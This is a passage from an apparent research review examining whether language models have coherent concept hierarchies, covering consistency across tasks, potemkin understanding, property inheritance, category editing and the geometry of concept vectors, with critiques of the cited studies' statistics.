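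Suresh and colleagues also gave the triplets and ratings to two Google models, FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2. The ratings from FLAN-T5-XXL did not reliably separate animals from tools. When asked whether a caiman or a crocodile is more similar to a shovel, FLAN-UL2 answered "Dangerous", which was neither option. Having models reason step by step brought their structures closer to people's, but it made only some models more coherent across tasks, and none came close to human coherence. The researchers suggest that people draw on the same conceptual "core" in all three tasks and that models may not have one.

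### How much of the instability is noise?

Most of GPT-3's incoherence involves a single task, the ratings. These also matched people's results badly, accounting for 51 percent of the variation in human ratings, 32 percent for features and 14 percent for triplets. Perhaps GPT-3 was simply bad at expressing similarity as a number. If two tasks measure exactly the same structure with independent random error, the expected result is roughly

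squared correlation ≈ reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2.

For example, if the feature lists had a reliability of 0.9 and the ratings only 0.5, their squared correlation would be about 0.45, even in a model with one perfectly stable structure. Suresh and colleagues report a reliability of 0.98 for people's ratings but none for GPT-3's. Without the ratings, the shared variance is 72 percent for GPT-3 and 96 percent for people. That gap is still clear, although people's triplets and ratings also shared only 72 percent.

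The feature lists may have a flaw too. GPT-3's original lists contained 786 concept-feature pairs, but when GPT-3 was asked about every possible pair, it answered "yes" to 7,845 of them, or 45 percent. Some increase makes sense, because nobody lists every feature of a hammer. But a general tendency to answer "yes" would also raise the number, and it would blur the differences between concepts.

The human figures might look worse with other concepts. People's triplet judgments and ratings separated animals sharply from tools but showed little structure within either group. Two sets of distances would share much of their variation even if they agreed only on this division. No participant did all three tasks, so the human figures show that groups of people share a structure but don't show whether each person's structure is stable.

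The result is mainly evidence about the broadest categories in a concept hierarchy. Like closeness in the Wikidata comparison, similarity can't show which of two concepts is broader.

Later work has mostly repeated the conclusion without settling these doubts. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites the study as showing a fundamental difference between people and models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* suggests otherwise. It derived one set of concept vectors from Llama 3 70B that predicted human similarity judgments, categories, and ratings of features in context. A model could therefore hold one structure that is good enough for several tasks, even if it doesn't always use that structure to answer. But this study compared the vectors with human data and did not compare the model's answers with one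 another. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) has a design that could link a model's internal representations to its answers, because it obtains triplet choices from both the model's layers and its prompted answers.

### Producing an answer and judging it

A simpler comparison uses only two tasks, producing an answer and judging whether that answer is right. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) gives an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Researchers call this inconsistency the generator-validator gap.

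The researchers either asked for both right and wrong answers or made the model choose between two options in random order, so that a model that always gave the same reply would score only about 50 percent. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8 percent of the time on average, ranging from 95.3 percent on general-knowledge questions to 52.0 percent on a task where it had to write in keeping with a persona whose beliefs conflicted with the assignment. The low consistency on the persona task probably reflects how well the model follows instructions more than how it uses concepts.

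Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, tested the gap on is-a edges. They measured how strongly a model favoured "mammal" as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of", and how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. Both scores are log-odds:

- generator score = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the answer's first token
- validator score = log(*P*(yes) / *P*(no))

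For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the two scores had a correlation of 0.76 across all edges, 0.55 among true edges and 0.45 among false ones. In one conflict, the model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

The lower correlation among true edges is weaker evidence of a conflict than it seems, because the generator score reflects what people usually say as well as what is true. A person completing "A poodle is a kind of" would probably say "dog", but would still agree that a poodle is a mammal. Several correct completions also split the probability. Gemma's yes/no scores separated true edges from false ones well. Given one of each, the true edge would score higher about 97 percent of the time.

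Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the model to rank its "yes" answers in the same order as its completions. The correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94, and reached 0.93 on a test with concepts absent from the training data. But the 97 percent figure fell to 93.5 percent. As with the paraphrase training by Elazar and colleagues, a developer can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. So a small gap in a model trained this way would be weaker evidence that both answers come from one concept.

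### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask whether a model that can define a concept can also use it. They start with *X*, the set of all strings relevant to a concept. For "haiku", *X* includes possible definitions and every poem that might be one. Their three main terms are:

- An *interpretation* is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1}, which marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct.
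- A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings *S* that rules out every human misunderstanding. If a person's interpretation matches *f*\* on all of *S*, it matches *f*\* everywhere.
- A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation matches *f*\* on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. Each string where the two differ is a *potemkin*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

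The theory assumes that people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly, so one good question exposes the error. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, passing an exam designed for people may show much less about what they understand.

The researchers used a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. They tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

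| Task after a correct definition | Published failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| classification | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would score 1, but the rates for generation and editing are not doubled. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three, which makes the error rates for generation and editing look lower than they were. Another version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, which can't be an average of the results in the same table, because no model scored below 0.47.

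In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem. When it then had to fill in a line to rhyme with one ending in "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they don't.

These failure rates measure agreement with labels from outside the model, so they can't show whether the model's concept is coherent. Some of the labels are also debatable. The bias labels record the majority view of psychologists who judged whether the writers of Reddit posts showed biases such as "naive cynicism". DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9 percent of the game theory examples but 41 percent of the bias examples. It may understand biases less well, but the labels could also account for part of the difference.

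The generation tasks also had other requirements. A model might have to illustrate a literary technique in a text about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In game theory, it might have to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. Many people who understand the concept would fail the game theory task at least once. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which studies a similar gap in reasoning about other people's beliefs, points out that applying such knowledge also takes contextual, commonsense or causal knowledge. A model can therefore fail an applied question even when it has the concept.

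The LessWrong post's more basic objection is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, so nobody knows how large the gap between defining and applying a concept would be for them. They also tried larger keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model that independently had a 90 percent chance of getting each question right would pass only 35 percent of the time.

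### Mistaken or in conflict?

A model that fails to use a concept might have a coherent but mistaken version of it, or its answers might come from conflicting versions. If a model had a coherent but mistaken version of a haiku, and always treated it as having 5, 8 and 5 syllables, it would write poems in that form and later classify them as haiku. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they showed each model its own output and asked whether it was an example of the concept.

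The incoherence score is twice the share of outputs that the model later labeled differently from what it was asked to produce. A model that labeled every output an example would score 1, because half of the outputs were meant to be non-examples.

The last column of the table comes from a second test of self-agreement. The researchers took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write five related questions. The model then wrote a correct answer to each, or one with a subtle error, and graded that answer separately. The published score for this test is also doubled.

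| Model | Incoherence score | Mismatches on own examples | Mismatches when grading own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 9.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.13 | 6.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 25% |
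| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% | 33% |

The two lowest incoherence scores belong to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. This is some evidence against Uceda-Sosa and colleagues' suggestion that fixing inconsistency may take new architectures, since reasoning models keep the same basic architecture and differ mainly in training and in how much text they produce before answering. But reasoning doesn't fully explain the scores, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than o1-mini, which is a reasoning model.

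DeepSeek-R1 rarely disagreed with its own examples, yet after defining a concept correctly it failed 39 percent of the generation tasks and 52 percent of the editing tasks. It may consistently use concepts that differ from the accepted ones, or its concepts may be sound and the tasks hard. When a model can choose any example, it can pick one from a textbook, and both the example and its later judgment of it will probably be right.

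The second test also makes it hard to treat the low scores as proof that a model's concepts are generally coherent. For o3-mini, mismatches rose from 1.5 percent to 33 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from nearly the worst result to the best. If each model had a fixed degree of conceptual coherence, we would expect the two tests to rank the models similarly. In the second test, models had to insert subtle errors and then find them, so it probably also measures that skill. Mancoridis and colleagues call its results a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a mismatch means that either the answer or the grade was wrong. But an arithmetic slip would also produce a mismatch, even if the model understood the concept being tested.

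High incoherence scores have the same problem. When a model has to produce an example, there are four possible results:

| Example | Model's later judgment | Counts as incoherent? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | "yes" | no | sound concept, or a memorised example |
| bad | "yes" | no | coherent mistake |
| bad | "no" | yes | failure to produce |
| good | "no" | yes | failure to judge |

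GPT-4o's failed rhyme belongs in the third row. The model judged the rhyme correctly, but like a person who knows what a rhyme is, it couldn't find one that fit. Such failures are also plausible because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* reports, even a reasoning model's accuracy on some tasks depends on how probable the right output is. A model may therefore write a common word where the rhyme needs a rare one, even though it can tell afterwards that the word doesn't fit.

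The published scores combine the last two rows, so we can't tell from GPT-4o's 32 percent how often its concepts conflicted. Independent labels for the examples would separate all four results. A model might still fail so regularly when producing examples that its concept is of little practical use, but that wouldn't show that it has two conflicting concepts.

All the models in these studies are now old, and there seem to be no published replications on models released in 2026. The Mancoridis test also needs adapting before researchers can learn much about hierarchies from it, because it measures whether a model can tell if an example fits one concept, not how two concepts relate. Its materials already contain at least one usable is-a relation. Under the paper's definitions, a strictly dominant strategy is always better than the alternatives, and a weakly dominant one is never worse and sometimes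 better, so every strictly dominant strategy is also weakly dominant. A researcher could ask a model for a strictly dominant strategy, check that it is one, and ask in a new conversation whether it is weakly dominant.

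## Do models carry properties and rules down the hierarchy?

Suppose someone tells a model that birds are daxable and asks whether sparrows are daxable. "Daxable" is an invented word, so no knowledge base lists the daxable animals and the model can't have memorised the answer. It could, however, infer the answer from an is-a edge linking sparrows to birds. Property inheritance is therefore a better test than asking whether a sparrow is a bird, which the model has probably read many times.

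A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the edge between "sparrow" and "bird", though. The two words occur in similar passages, so a model that extended new properties to anything similar would also answer "yes". Researchers have tried several designs, which differ in what information they give the model and what it must supply itself.

| Design | What researchers tell the model | What the model has to supply |
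|---|---|---|
| made-up animals | a wug is a robin | robins can fly |
| made-up properties | birds are daxable | sparrows are birds |
| policies | a rule about surgeons | which specialists are surgeons |
| changed categories | a Labrador is now a kind of cat | which properties change as a result |

### Made-up animals

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 models with pairs of sentences. In the simplest pairs, a model passed if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin". The next set used a made-up animal, and "can fly" had to be more probable for a wug when the wug was described as a robin than when it was described as a penguin. The hardest set described two made-up animals together ("A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin."), and "can fly" had to be more probable for the wug than for the dax.

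On pairs about animals, where guessing would score 50 percent, the models averaged 67.1 percent on the simplest set and 68.9 percent with one made-up animal. With two made-up animals, they averaged 59.2 percent when the irrelevant one came first and 47.2 percent when it came second, just before the conclusion. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, fell to about 24 percent when the irrelevant animal came second. It usually gave the property to whichever animal was mentioned last.

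The models also got some answers right despite lacking the knowledge they were supposed to pass on, which Misra and colleagues call spurious success. When a model had wrongly favoured flying penguins over flying robins, it still favoured the robin wug over the penguin wug 41.3 percent of the time. These answers match the reference but are inconsistent with the model's own answer about penguins and robins, since a model that favours flying penguins over flying robins should also favour the penguin wug.

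These models were small and worked without examples. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, gave 12 models of up to 13 billion parameters as many as six worked examples. Many of the models did about as well with made-up animals as with real ones. But when they replaced the conclusion with a question, such as which of the two animals has a flat tail, several models copied the pattern in the examples and chose by position. Models trained to follow instructions stayed above chance on both versions, although OLMo-7B-Instruct favoured the first animal even when every example pointed to the second.

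The 2022 failures therefore don't show that models can't make the inference, but the ability is not very stable, since it disappears when a statement becomes a question. Both studies also put the is-a edge in the prompt, so neither shows which edges a model already has.

### Made-up properties

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) gave the model a premise such as "birds are daxable" and asked whether something else was daxable, without saying whether it was a kind of bird. They used 44 broad categories and 1,281 narrower ones.

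To separate category membership from similarity, they matched the members of each category with an equal number of non-members. Half of the non-members were the most similar things outside the category, and half were the least similar. They measured similarity in two ways. One compares vectors for word senses, which a language model computed from text. The other, SPoSE, comes from people's choices of the odd one out among three things. On SPoSE, "bird" has a similarity of 0.95 to "eagle", 0.92 to "bee" and 0.82 to "penguin", so a model that relied on similarity alone would extend a bird's new property to bees before penguins.

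The study tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. The models said "yes" for members and "no" for non-members in 79 to 90 percent of cases. When the question named a different property from the premise, they answered "no" 83 to 98 percent of the time, so they weren't just saying "yes" to everything.

Models were also more likely to extend a category's property to similar things, whether or not those things were members. The average probability of "yes" was still usually below 50 percent for similar non-members and mostly above 50 percent for dissimilar members. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that both category membership and similarity explain the answers. They also report correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 between SPoSE similarity and the probability of "yes". But members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are, so even a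 model that used only membership would show some correlation. The comparisons within members and within non-members are better evidence that similarity has its own effect.

The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people's judgments also depend on similarity. His participants were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, though they agreed that both were birds.

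The accuracy figures measure agreement with an existing dataset and WordNet, which supplied the category labels. As with transitivity, a test of internal consistency would score inheritance only across the edges that the model accepts.

### Swapping part of the activations

Rodriguez and colleagues also looked for the part of the activations that carries category membership. Their method, distributed alignment search, works roughly like this:

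1. Take two prompts that differ only in the thing they ask about. Both say that birds are daxable, but one asks about robins and the other about orchids.
2. Record the activations at one layer and one token while the model processes the robin prompt.
3. Learn a rotation of the activation vector that gathers the information "the second thing is a kind of the first" into some of its coordinates.
4. Copy those coordinates from the robin prompt into the orchid prompt, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

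The score is the share of swaps that produce the answer expected if the model's answer depended on membership in this way. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, swaps worked best around the last token of the thing's name, at about layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma. Because a flexible method can find meaningless patterns, the researchers repeated the procedure with the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no", and the scores were always lower.

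They then tested the learned swaps on hard cases only, meaning dissimilar members such as penguins and similar non-members such as bees.

| Model | SPoSE, all cases | SPoSE, hard cases | Word senses, all cases | Word senses, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 63% | 86% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 65% | 88% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 63% | 87% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

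Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled in the models. I think the drop in score on hard cases is harder to interpret than they suggest. The score measures how often a model gives the answer that the category labels require, and the models make mistakes even without a swap. Across all cases, the swap scores are within four points of the models' ordinary accuracy. If the models are also less accurate on the hard cases, even a swap that carried only membership would score lower there. Comparing the swap scores with ordinary accuracy on the hard cases would help test this. The drop is also much smaller when word senses define the hard cases.

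The experiment still shows that the model uses whatever information the coordinates carry, because swapping them changed its answers. Such use is one of Harding's criteria for a representation, and questions alone can't establish it.

### When refusing to inherit is correct

"Birds fly" is a generic statement, meaning that it expresses a regularity and allows exceptions. *Know your exceptions* (2024), a paper on representing exceptions in knowledge bases, notes that such a statement doesn't specify how many birds fly. It doesn't simply mean "most birds fly" either. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false although most Canadians are, while "ducks lay eggs" is true although only some ducks do.

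A model that accepts "birds fly" but denies that penguins fly is therefore right, as is one that denies that pizza marinara has cheese. More specific information overrides more general information, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken call the Penguin Principle. They tested 28 models on this and 19 other patterns of reasoning with generics, using expert judgments as the standard. Several leading models did well, but most either failed to separate reasonable assumptions from strict deductions or treated generics as statements about every member. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy, by about 11 percent on average among models that had scored above 75 percent without it.

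*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) describes a simple test of how a model interprets a generic such as "Birds fly". The researchers asked whether the generic is true, then asked again after adding "Penguins don't fly" to the prompt. The answer should stay "yes". To check that any change came from the exception, they also tried adding an ordinary example ("Owls fly") and an irrelevant fact about hoes.

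An inheritance test should therefore treat strict rules and generics differently. The table assumes that the model classifies sparrows and penguins, but not bees, as birds.

| What the model is told | Question about | Coherent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every bird is daxable. | penguins | yes |
| Birds are daxable. | sparrows | yes, by default |
| Birds are daxable. | penguins | "yes" or "not necessarily" |
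| Birds are daxable, but penguins aren't. | penguins | no |
| Birds are daxable, but penguins aren't. | sparrows | still yes, by default |
| Birds are daxable. | bees | no reason to say yes |

This matters for the similarity results because Rodriguez and colleagues used the generic form. A model may be less likely to call penguins daxable because a generic rule allows exceptions, and an unusual bird could be one. That can't explain why models were more likely to call similar non-members daxable, since a rule about birds gives no reason to expect anything about bees. Repeating the experiment with "every bird" would show how much less likely models are to apply the rule to unusual members when it allows no exceptions.

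### Plausibility from specific to general

Exceptions also affect how a model's judgments should change along a chain of concepts. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, examines how plausible models rate an event as its subject or object becomes more general. "A penguin flies" is implausible, "a bird flies" is plausible, and "an animal flies" is somewhat less so. Porada expects plausibility to rise until the concept reaches the right level of generality, then fall. He and three colleagues first published this work in *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* (2021).

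He uses two measures of inconsistency. Both take every run of three neighbouring scores, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, along a chain from WordNet.

- *Concavity Delta* is the average amount by which the middle score falls below the mean of its neighbours. For each run, this is (*a*₁ + *a*₃)/2 − *a*₂, or zero if that is negative.
- *Local Extremum Rate* is the share of runs in which the middle score is higher than both neighbours or lower than both.

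In an invented example, two models score how plausible it is that each of these things flies.

| | penguin | bird | animal | organism | object | Concavity Delta | Local Extremum Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Erratic model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1 |

For the erratic model, the middle run is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. Its middle score is 0.55 below the average of its neighbours, 0.85. The other two runs add nothing, so the average over the three runs is 0.55/3, or about 0.18. The orderly model has one local extremum, at "bird", where the peak should be.

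Porada tested models built on RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT. A version trained to judge plausibility had a Local Extremum Rate of 0.52 on one dataset and 0.51 on the other. Without that training, the rates were 0.70 and 0.65. These are close to chance, since the second of three independent random numbers is the highest or lowest two-thirds of the time. One of the study's models rated it plausible that a person breathes but not that a dentist does.

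These measures test internal consistency because they compare a model's scores with one another and use WordNet only to order the concepts. But they don't detect contradictions, because something plausible for one concept needn't be plausible for the concepts below or above it. A person can plausibly give birth but a man can't, and a baby can plausibly fit in a shoebox but a person can't.

A model can even score well by ignoring exceptions. Porada's most consistent model, ConceptMax, had a Local Extremum Rate of zero. It scores an event by taking the highest plausibility among the event and all its more general versions, so it can never rate "a penguin flies" as less plausible than "a bird flies". ConceptMax matched human judgments better than ordinary RoBERTa overall, so this kind of generalising often helps, but Porada leaves open how to build a consistent model that handles exceptions.

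### Policies in general terms

Written policies usually state their exceptions, so they come closer to strict inheritance. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues (2024) wrote ten short policies about medical staff, such as "Only surgeons are required to work no more than four days per week." They asked 14 questions about each policy, using two question forms for each of seven kinds of specialist.

The nine models got 14 to 66 percent of the individual answers wrong. They were inconsistent on 40 to 100 percent of the policies, meaning they got some answers about a policy right and others wrong. Mixtral 8x7B was the least inconsistent, at 40 percent.

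Like the IBM inheritance clusters, this measures agreement with the knowledge base more than consistency. A model that rejected one edge of the hierarchy and answered consistently with that would also get some answers right and others wrong.

The errors were also more concentrated than expected if models occasionally missed an edge. Mixtral gave 19 wrong answers out of 140, all in four of the ten policies. If these errors had fallen at random, about nine policies would have contained at least one. The model may have misunderstood particular policies, or the questions may have been unclear. One policy allows only pediatric surgeons to operate on patients under 18, but the question was whether every specialist of a given kind may "treat or operate on" them. Pediatricians treat children without operating, so either answer is defensible.

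These models are old and the sample is small, so the percentages are weak evidence about a 2026 model. The design is still valuable because it resembles how a hospital would use a chatbot. It would test internal consistency if researchers also asked each model which specialists it considers surgeons and scored its answers against that list.

### Changing a category

If a model stores "barks" once, under "dog", and applies it to Labradors through an is-a link, then moving Labradors to another category should change whether they bark. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) tested this in *TAXI* with 976 changes, such as turning a cobra into a dog. They changed only the category, then asked multiple-choice questions about the properties. They made the changes in Llama 2 7B using three methods: further training on the new statement, ROME (which makes a targeted change to the weights), and an instruction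 in the prompt to imagine that the change was true.

| | No change | Further training | ROME | Instruction in prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| names the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | not tested |
| properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

After further training, the model named the new category almost every time, but on questions about the properties that should have changed, it did no better than chance (roughly 25 percent). The other two methods did better, but only about half as well as 19 people given the same instruction to imagine the change.

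Success here is stronger evidence than failure. If changing one edge also changes properties that weren't part of the edit, the model must connect the category with those properties. Failure is harder to interpret, because the method may have changed little besides how the model completes "A Labrador is a type of", or the model may have learned separately that Labradors bark and kept that fact after the move. People surely know that fact directly too, and this doesn't mean they lack a hierarchy.

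Unusual examples such as the Pekingese, which appear less often in the model's training data, were easier to change than familiar ones such as the Labrador. This fits the explanation that separate copies interfere, but the difference was only one to five percentage points.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided old facts by inventing everything. They continued training existing models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about eight made-up things. These things formed a hierarchy, but the sentences never named a category. They only stated properties, and things in the same category shared more of them. One thing then received a property of its own, and the researchers measured whether the model extended it to the closest relative:

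advantage = log *p*(relative's property | target) − average log *p*(property from another category | target),

averaged over several wordings. The advantage was positive, so the models favoured properties from within the category. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the preference disappeared. The models must have formed the grouping from the training data, since no knowledge base contains these things. This is evidence of grouping, but not of inheritance from a broader concept. The property moved sideways between relatives, which logic never requires, and it didn't pass down an is-a edge.

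The researchers then trained models on a new grouping of the same things. The old grouping faded, but these models learned the new one less well than models that had never learned the old one. A few examples in the prompt overrode a learned grouping, so a model may use different categories in a particular conversation from the ones it learned in training.

Larger models extended properties within categories less strongly than smaller ones after the same amount of training on the made-up facts. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts quickly and so need to group them less. If so, a larger model might keep more of a Labrador's old properties after someone moved it to another category. *TAXI* can't show whether this happens, because it tested only one size of model.

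## Is there a hierarchy in the model's activations?

Researchers can often read a word's category from the vectors inside a language model, and they can sometimes change the model's answer by editing those vectors. This is good evidence that models group concepts. The evidence that they order concepts from general to specific is weaker, because some of the geometric patterns that seemed to show this order also appear with meaningless categories and in vectors built from word counts.

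### Directions and probes

Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model that two of the main studies use, this space has 2,048 dimensions. A direction in the space is an arrow *w*, and the dot product *w* · *h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … measures how far an activation *h* extends along it.

The simplest probes compute this dot product. To build one for "animal", researchers collect activations for animal words and other words, and a program chooses *w* so that the animal words score high and the rest score low. If new animal words also score high, the activations carry information about whether a word names an animal, in a form that later layers could easily extract. The model may still not use this information, which is why Harding's criteria for a representation also include use.

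In the last layer, anyone can calculate what a direction does to the output. The model stores a fixed vector *g*(*y*) for each token *y*, the token's unembedding vector, and compares it with the final activation ℓ to get the probability that *y* comes next:

*P*(*y*) = exp(ℓ · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(ℓ · *g*(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding a vector *v* to ℓ changes the log-odds between two tokens by *v* · (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)), whatever text the model is processing.

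### A right angle between general and specific

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from what a vector for "animal" ought to do. Adding it to the final activation should make animal words more probable, but it shouldn't favour mammals over birds. Every animal word must therefore get the same score from the animal vector. They prove that, if such vectors exist, the step from a general concept to a specific one is orthogonal to the general concept's vector, which means that the two meet at a right angle:

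ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

For a two-dimensional example, let the concept vectors be animal = (1, 0), mammal = (1, 1) and bird = (1, −1). The table gives the dot product of each concept vector with each of three word vectors.

| | dog (1, 1) | sparrow (1, −1) | tulip (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| mammal (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| bird (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each concept vector gives all its members the same positive score and everything else zero. The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1), and its dot product with the animal vector is zero, as the theorem requires. Adding three times the animal vector to the final activation raises the scores of "dog" and "sparrow" by 3 each. The odds of "dog" against "tulip" grow by a factor of *e*³, or about 20, while the odds of "dog" against "sparrow" stay the same. If "dog" were at (1.5, 1), its score would rise by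 4.5, so steering towards animals would also make "dog" more likely relative to "sparrow".

Whether two vectors meet at a right angle depends on the scale of each dimension. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector turns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal, into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which aren't. Halving the first coordinate of the final activation cancels the change, so the model's output stays the same. The output therefore can't tell us which scale is right. Park and colleagues choose one by whitening the word vectors:

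*g*(*y*) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(*y*) − E[γ]),

where γ(*y*) is the original vector. This subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. The claim about right angles holds under the inner product (the rule for computing dot products) that results.

They tested it on WordNet with Gemma 2B, using the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 70 percent of its words and scored the rest. On a scale where a perfect member scores 1, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words scored close to 0 too. The step from a parent's vector to its child's was nearly at a right angle to the parent's vector, with a cosine close to zero. Results for LLaMA-3-8B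 were largely similar.

The researchers then added the difference between "animal" and "plant" to the final activation. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds for a pair of words one standard deviation from the average would change by a factor of more than three. Since the effect of a change in the last layer is a dot product, this experiment tests the same geometry a second time and doesn't show how the model reasons about animals.

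### Right angles by default

With thousands of dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly orthogonal. In *n* dimensions, the cosine between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this near-orthogonality and the whitening explain the result. They repeated the analysis with emotions, nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and with random vectors in place of the trained ones, and reported much the same geometry each time.

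They also give an argument that doesn't depend on chance. Suppose that the words *a*, *b* and *c* have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. We invent a category "blegg" that contains all three and a subcategory "lant" that contains only *a*. If a category's vector is the average of its words, then

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

Any made-up hierarchy over such words passes the test. (The version of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* on the forum LessWrong adds the vectors instead of averaging them. That gives −2, but averaging repairs the argument.)

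Park replied under the post that its emotion plot never estimated a vector for "joy". Using the post's own word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between "joy" and "sadness", ten times the standard deviation for random vectors. He agreed that the first version of his paper lacked baselines, and the next version added these:

- *Random parents.* When the researchers replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, the cosine was far from zero.
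- *Shuffled words.* When they shuffled the word vectors but kept the categories nested, the right angles remained, as the "blegg" argument predicts.
- *Separate samples.* When they estimated each concept from its own random 70 percent of words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's, the right angles survived for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones.

The random-parent control is weaker than it looks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the control's result follows mostly from the random vector having nonzero length. If a child's vector *c* and a random parent's vector *r* are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between *c* − *r* and *r* is −1/√2, or about −0.71, so the control would be far from zero with or without a hierarchy.

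Separate samples are a better control, but they mainly detect whether the words in a category resemble one another. If the words were unrelated, with vectors at right angles, separate samples would push the cosine to about −0.24 for a child with half of the parent's words and −0.16 for one with a quarter. Park and colleagues mention −0.2 for their shuffled vectors. Real animal words share a component, so any 70 percent of them have nearly the same average and the cosine hardly moves. A cosine near zero is also expected, because when a category's vector is the average of its words, the steps to its subcategories must cancel out along the parent's direction.

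So the right angles add little to the simpler finding, supported by the controls, that words from the same WordNet category have similar vectors. Related concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors in Gemma (unlike in the two-dimensional example), and shuffling the words removed this similarity.

### Geometry from word counts

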